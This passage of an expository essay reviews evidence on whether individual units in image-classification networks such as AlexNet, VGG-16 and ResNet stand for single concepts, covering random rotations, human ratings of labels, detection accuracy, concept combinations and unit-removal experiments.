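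u = (l + b) / √2 and v = (b − l) / √2

A later layer can recover *l* and *b* by adding and subtracting the mixtures, so the network has lost no information. But neither new unit responds to just one thing, and both would probably have a lower IoU.

A difference in scale between two units can hinder such a rotation. If the lamp unit's activation *l* goes up to 100 and the bed unit's activation *b* only up to 1, even a very small rotation makes the bed unit carry mostly lamp signal, which disrupts every later layer that relies on it. If both have the same scale, a small rotation changes little, so the network can move gradually from clean units to mixed ones without losing accuracy along the way.

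This is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues present it only as an intuition, and AlexNet's design gives a reason to doubt it. After each convolution, the network sets each unit's negative activations to zero. Take a strong lamp signal with no bed (l = 2, b = 0) and a moderate signal for both (l = 1, b = 1). In each case, *u* is 1.41 and *v* is zero or below, so *v* becomes 0 and later layers receive the same values for both. Separate lamp and bed units would preserve the difference, which gives them some advantage with or without batch normalisation. A direct test would be to look for a rotation of the normalised layer that restores the lost matches.

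ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which both use batch normalisation, ranked first and second by number of unique concepts, ahead of three older designs without it. Their far larger number of units may partly explain this, since VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation, has the highest ratio of concepts to units.

However, width can't be the whole explanation. ResNet-18 also uses batch normalisation, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units, the same as VGG-16's. In the list Mu and Andreas published, 65% of its first 40 units match a single concept, a higher share than AlexNet's 40%. They used a shorter concept list and fewer kinds of image, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the higher share is hard to reconcile with the idea that batch normalisation generally destroys matches.

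The shortcuts in ResNets may explain the difference. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, unit by unit. If one block rotated its axes, its output would no longer line up with what the other blocks add, so all the blocks would have to rotate together. AlexNet has no shortcuts, so its layers can change their axes more independently. If this is right, the effect of batch normalisation on the share depends on the architecture, and the drop in AlexNet can't serve as an estimate for other networks.

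## Does a match show that the unit stands for that concept?

A unit that matches "lamp" doesn't necessarily stand for lamps. Random mixtures of the layer's units might match concepts just as often, in which case the match wouldn't distinguish this unit from a random mixture. People who look at the images that activate the unit might reject the label. The unit might also fire on many things besides lamps.

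### Mixing the units at random

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found no difference between single units in a network's higher layers and random combinations of those units. They suggested that meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units. If so, labelling single units would be arbitrary, because any other way of dividing up the layer would give equally good labels.

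Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of AlexNet. At each image position, the layer's 256 units produce a list of 256 numbers, f(x). The researchers multiplied this list by a random matrix Q:

r = Q f(x)

Each number in the new list *r* is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. Q is orthogonal, so it rotates the activations without stretching them, and the squares of the weights in each sum add up to 1. A typical weight is therefore about 1/16, and no single unit dominates the sum.

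The rotation loses no information, because multiplying *r* by the transposed matrix Qᵀ recovers the original list. If *g* is the rest of the network, g(Qᵀr) gives the same predictions as before. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer directly, by resetting AlexNet's fully connected layers and retraining them on Places365. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original layer and to 51.7% with the rotated one.

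But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique concepts than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the number of concepts fell as α grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number fell in both networks, and fell more in the Places365 network, which had more concepts to begin with. These figures count unique concepts, so the share of units that match a concept may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

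The contradiction with the 2013 result probably comes from how each group judged a direction. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) note in *Net2Vec* that Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated each random combination, and these looked coherent. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination whose top images consistently show heads, but across all of Broden its IoU for "head" is lower than the best single unit's. So top images can look convincing even for a random direction. The hand counts and CLIP-Dissect also rely on top images, so their results need to be read with care. Their shares would mean more if someone had applied the same procedure to a rotated layer.

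### Why the units are special

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) attributes the advantage of single units to ReLU, the step that sets negative activations to zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so swapping two units or doubling one of them has the same effect before or after ReLU, but mixing them does not. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and −1. The 45-degree rotation from the batch normalisation example turns these into 1.41 and −2.83, and ReLU then leaves 1.41 and 0. Applying ReLU first leaves 3 and 0, which the rotation turns into 2.12 and −2.12.

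Godfrey and colleagues prove that reordering units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only invertible linear changes that can be made before a ReLU and undone by another linear change after it. When they applied a random rotation just before a ReLU in a small five-layer network and retrained the later layers, the network lost much more accuracy than when they reordered and rescaled the units. AlexNet recovered from its rotation because that rotation came after the ReLU, where it lost no information.

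This suggests that single units should lose their advantage in layers without a ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the output of a block in three ImageNet networks and reported the share of units that matched a concept, rather than the number of concepts.

| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Matched share as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
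| ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The two networks without the ReLU also started with far fewer matched units. The theory explains why their shares didn't fall, but not why ConvNeXt's rose. The share also rose in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

A rotated copy of the layer, whose directions are random mixtures of the units, is therefore a useful baseline for any matched share. In ConvNeXt, random mixtures match concepts more often than the units do, so a unit's match is not evidence that training dedicated a unit to that concept. In AlexNet and the normal ResNet-50, the units match more often than random mixtures, so training has favoured the units in some way.

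Units can match concepts better than random directions do without each having a single meaning. Suppose every unit in a layer responded to three unrelated things. A random mixture of 256 such units would respond to hundreds of things and match any one of them even less well, so the experiment would have the same result. The experiment also compares units only with random directions, and other directions might match concepts better than either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that by searching instead of drawing at random, researchers have often found combinations of units that encode a single feature.

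### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places205. Each worker saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrases came from either Network Dissection or people, and the workers did not know which. The test covered only units that people had already found interpretable. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of all units in the layer that had an accepted Network Dissection label.

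| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted | Accepted labels as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| Conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| Conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| Conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| Conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The 71% for conv5 is the share of its 194 interpretable units, about 138, for which workers accepted the program's label. This differs from the matched share, which is a percentage of all 256 units and depends on an IoU cutoff instead of people's votes.

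That is more than the 99 to 102 units that pass the 0.04 cutoff in the late snapshots of a similar network. If the rated network had about as many matched units, workers must have accepted at least 36 labels that scored below the cutoff. The cutoff therefore seems to exclude a fair number of units whose labels look right to people.

The results also varied by type of concept. For the 114 conv5 units that people had described as objects, workers accepted 75% of the program's labels and 90% of the human phrases. For the 23 texture units, they accepted 39% and 96%. Scenes were the only type for which workers accepted a larger share of the program's labels (86%) than of the human phrases (81%).

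Workers could accept a phrase that fitted eight of the 15 images, so their approval doesn't rule out a second meaning for the unit. Their approval may also depend on the kind of picture they see. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed volunteers panels of 100 artificial images optimised to excite one unit of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Five or six people judged whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common.

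At least 80% of the people shown the artificial images said yes for only 4.3% of conv5's units, or about 11 of 256. In the Places network, people working from photographs had described 135 conv5 units as responding to objects or scenes. The networks differ, and the artificial images were hard to interpret even for output units. Only 59% of those reached the 80% level, although each had been trained to recognise one named class. The 4.3% therefore probably underestimates how many units respond to objects, but the gap shows how much people's judgments can depend on the pictures they see.

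### Below the strongest activations

Network Dissection cannot show whether a unit responds to only one concept, because it keeps only the best label and uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations. Even within that 0.5%, some units respond to more than one thing. For example, Zhou and colleagues point out a GoogLeNet unit that fires on both jets and white ellipsoids.

Oikarinen and Weng checked how well CLIP-Dissect's labels describe images that activate a unit less strongly. They took the units with the clearest labels in two layers of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple concepts fitted these wider ranges better.

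As Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge, some drift is unavoidable because the probing images include few examples of each complex concept. The top 1% of a collection of 100,000 images is 1,000 images. Broden averages 491 images per object, so even a perfect unit for a typical object would have images in its top 1% that hardly activated it. Ranks alone are not enough to distinguish this harmless case from a unit that responds substantially to other things. But the weaker activations do affect predictions, as the blanking experiment with clustered explanations showed.

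### Hits and false alarms

Gale and colleagues asked the stricter question of how well a unit's activation would work as a test for an object. A unit is a good test if it fires on most pictures of the object (many hits) and rarely on anything else (few false alarms).

One test used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. A unit in the network's first fully connected layer looked like a near-perfect detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly showed one. But the full set included 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 photographs misses 95% of the monarchs. The unit did not activate at all on 72 of the monarch photographs.

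With a lower threshold, the unit detects more of the monarch butterflies but also responds to many other images. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, more than 99% of the images that activated the unit were not monarchs. No hidden unit that Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet came close to separating a class perfectly. The best unit ranked 8% of the images in its class above every image from other classes.

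The 99% is so high partly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that fired on 90% of monarchs and 10% of everything else would produce about 1,100 hits and 72,000 false alarms, so more than 98% of the images above its threshold would be wrong. A high proportion of false alarms is nearly inevitable for a rare class unless the unit is extremely selective. Missing 95% of the butterflies at the strict threshold is a more serious failing.

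The butterfly unit has no activation map, so Network Dissection could not have labelled it. For a more direct check, Gale and colleagues took all the units that Network Dissection had matched to "bus" in three layers and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to one of the three bus classes.

| Network | Matched "bus" units | Highest IoU | Buses in the top 100 images of the unit with the highest IoU | Most buses in the top 100 images of any of these units |
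|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 (two units) | 45 and 53 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |

Only three of the 49 units had buses in more than half of their top 100 images, and several had none. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average. Still, every unit was more active on buses than on other images, and the average activation of one VGG-16 unit was eight times as high for buses. But most of the units responded at least as strongly to something else.

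Gale and colleagues don't list what was in the other images. Some may have shown trams or lorries, which are separate classes in ImageNet, and a unit that confuses these with buses is not polysemantic in any interesting sense. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false positive. These explanations are less convincing for the unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet GoogLeNet, which had no labelled buses in its top 100 images.

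Bau and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2020 using a different measure. Unit 150 of their VGG-16 matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of airplane images accepted and the percentage of other images rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

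The two conclusions are compatible. If unit 150 makes both kinds of error at the same rate, it fires on 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of everything else. In a collection with equal numbers of images from all 1,000 classes, that is about 84 false alarms for every hit. The unit's firing is good evidence of an airplane because it makes one much more likely, but most images that activate the unit at this threshold have no airplane label.

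High false-alarm rates don't prove that a unit has several meanings either. Gale and colleagues suggest that their units respond to unknown features that happen to be more common in one class. The butterfly unit, for example, might respond to orange patches with dark edges. It would then have a single meaning, and "monarch butterfly" would be the wrong name for it.

### Concepts spread over several units

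Fong and Vedaldi started from the concept instead of the unit. For each concept in Broden that has outlines, their method, Net2Vec, learns how to combine all the units of a layer into the best possible mask:

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit *k* is above its activation threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, which gives the unit's mask. The weight wₖ sets how much that mask contributes to the total. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the final mask includes every pixel above 0.5. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

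Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single unit for each concept in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In conv5, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts. In a second task, deciding whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88.1%. They computed these scores on images they had not used to fit the weights, so the extra weights did not guarantee an improvement. Where the single unit did better, the concept usually had very few training examples or was very small in the image.

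A small number of units was often enough. In the outlining task, performance peaked at about eight of the 256 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses 16 units per concept in one of its baseline methods.

The results also help explain why so few units in self-supervised networks match a concept. Combining units improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels, but by a factor of five to six in self-supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. These networks may therefore encode more about objects than their few object units suggest.

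However, a concept can be spread over many units even if each unit has only one meaning. The six lamp units in the 2014 scene network each preferred a different type of lamp, so combining them would outline lamps better than any one of them. The gain from combining units shows that a single unit represents a concept incompletely, but not whether that unit also represents something else.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same unit was the best match for different concepts. In conv1, about 15% of units were each the best for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, while many units in other layers were never the best for any. Some sharing is inevitable because the classification task had 1,189 concepts and conv5 has only 256 units, so the average would be 4.6 concepts per unit even if most of the matches were poor. Some of the shared concepts are also closely related. Unit 66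 in conv5 responds to sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torsos of pastoral animals.

For concepts such as "dog" and "train", they found that the best single unit had an IoU of exactly zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The dataset-wide IoU does not show these failures. The combined masks were informative for most of the examples they inspected, including many of the low-scoring ones.

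Still, for 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU tended to receive larger positive weights in the combination. A match therefore usually identifies a unit that helps represent the concept, but rarely one that represents it alone.

### Removing units

None of these tests shows whether the network uses a unit's response to the matched concept. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing the unit damages what the network does with that concept.

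In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, again using balanced accuracy. For each kind of scene, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on training images, then tested removing groups of them on new images.

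| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing a ski resort match snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are all plausible clues. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

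Units that ranked among the four most important for many kinds of scene also matched concepts more closely, as measured by IoU, than units that were important for only one kind or none. This is good evidence that the matches aren't just coincidences with no effect on the network's output.

The removal experiment is weaker evidence that each unit stands for its label alone. The researchers chose the 20 units by the damage their removal caused, not by their labels, and measured the effect on recognising ski resorts rather than snow. If the snow unit also fired on white walls, removing it would do the same damage to "ski resort". A unit with two meanings would also matter to more kinds of scene than a unit with one, so importance for many scenes can't show whether a unit has one meaning or two. Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of a polysemantic unit would require checking the effect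 on each suspected meaning.

Freiesleben was unimpressed by the group's earlier removal study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). He reports that removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He also points out that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", and expects that removing them all would make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. The 2020 results, which he doesn't discuss, show that removing a group of well-chosen units can do far more damage. But neither study appears to have tested how well a classifier recognises a concept after all the units that match it are removed.

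A small effect from removing one unit is hard to interpret because other units may detect the same concept. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few and some for none, and that different units often carried the same features. For example, removing a unit that stands only for lamps would change little if five other lamp units remained.

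The test that comes closest to Freiesleben's second condition used a network that generates pictures of churches. Because the pictures show whether a concept is present, Bau and colleagues could remove tree units and check for trees. When they removed 20 of these units, the area covered by trees fell by more than half, while other objects stayed intact. The network also filled in parts of buildings that trees had hidden. These units clearly help to produce trees and seem to do little else, but the remaining trees suggest that even 20 units did not account for the whole concept.
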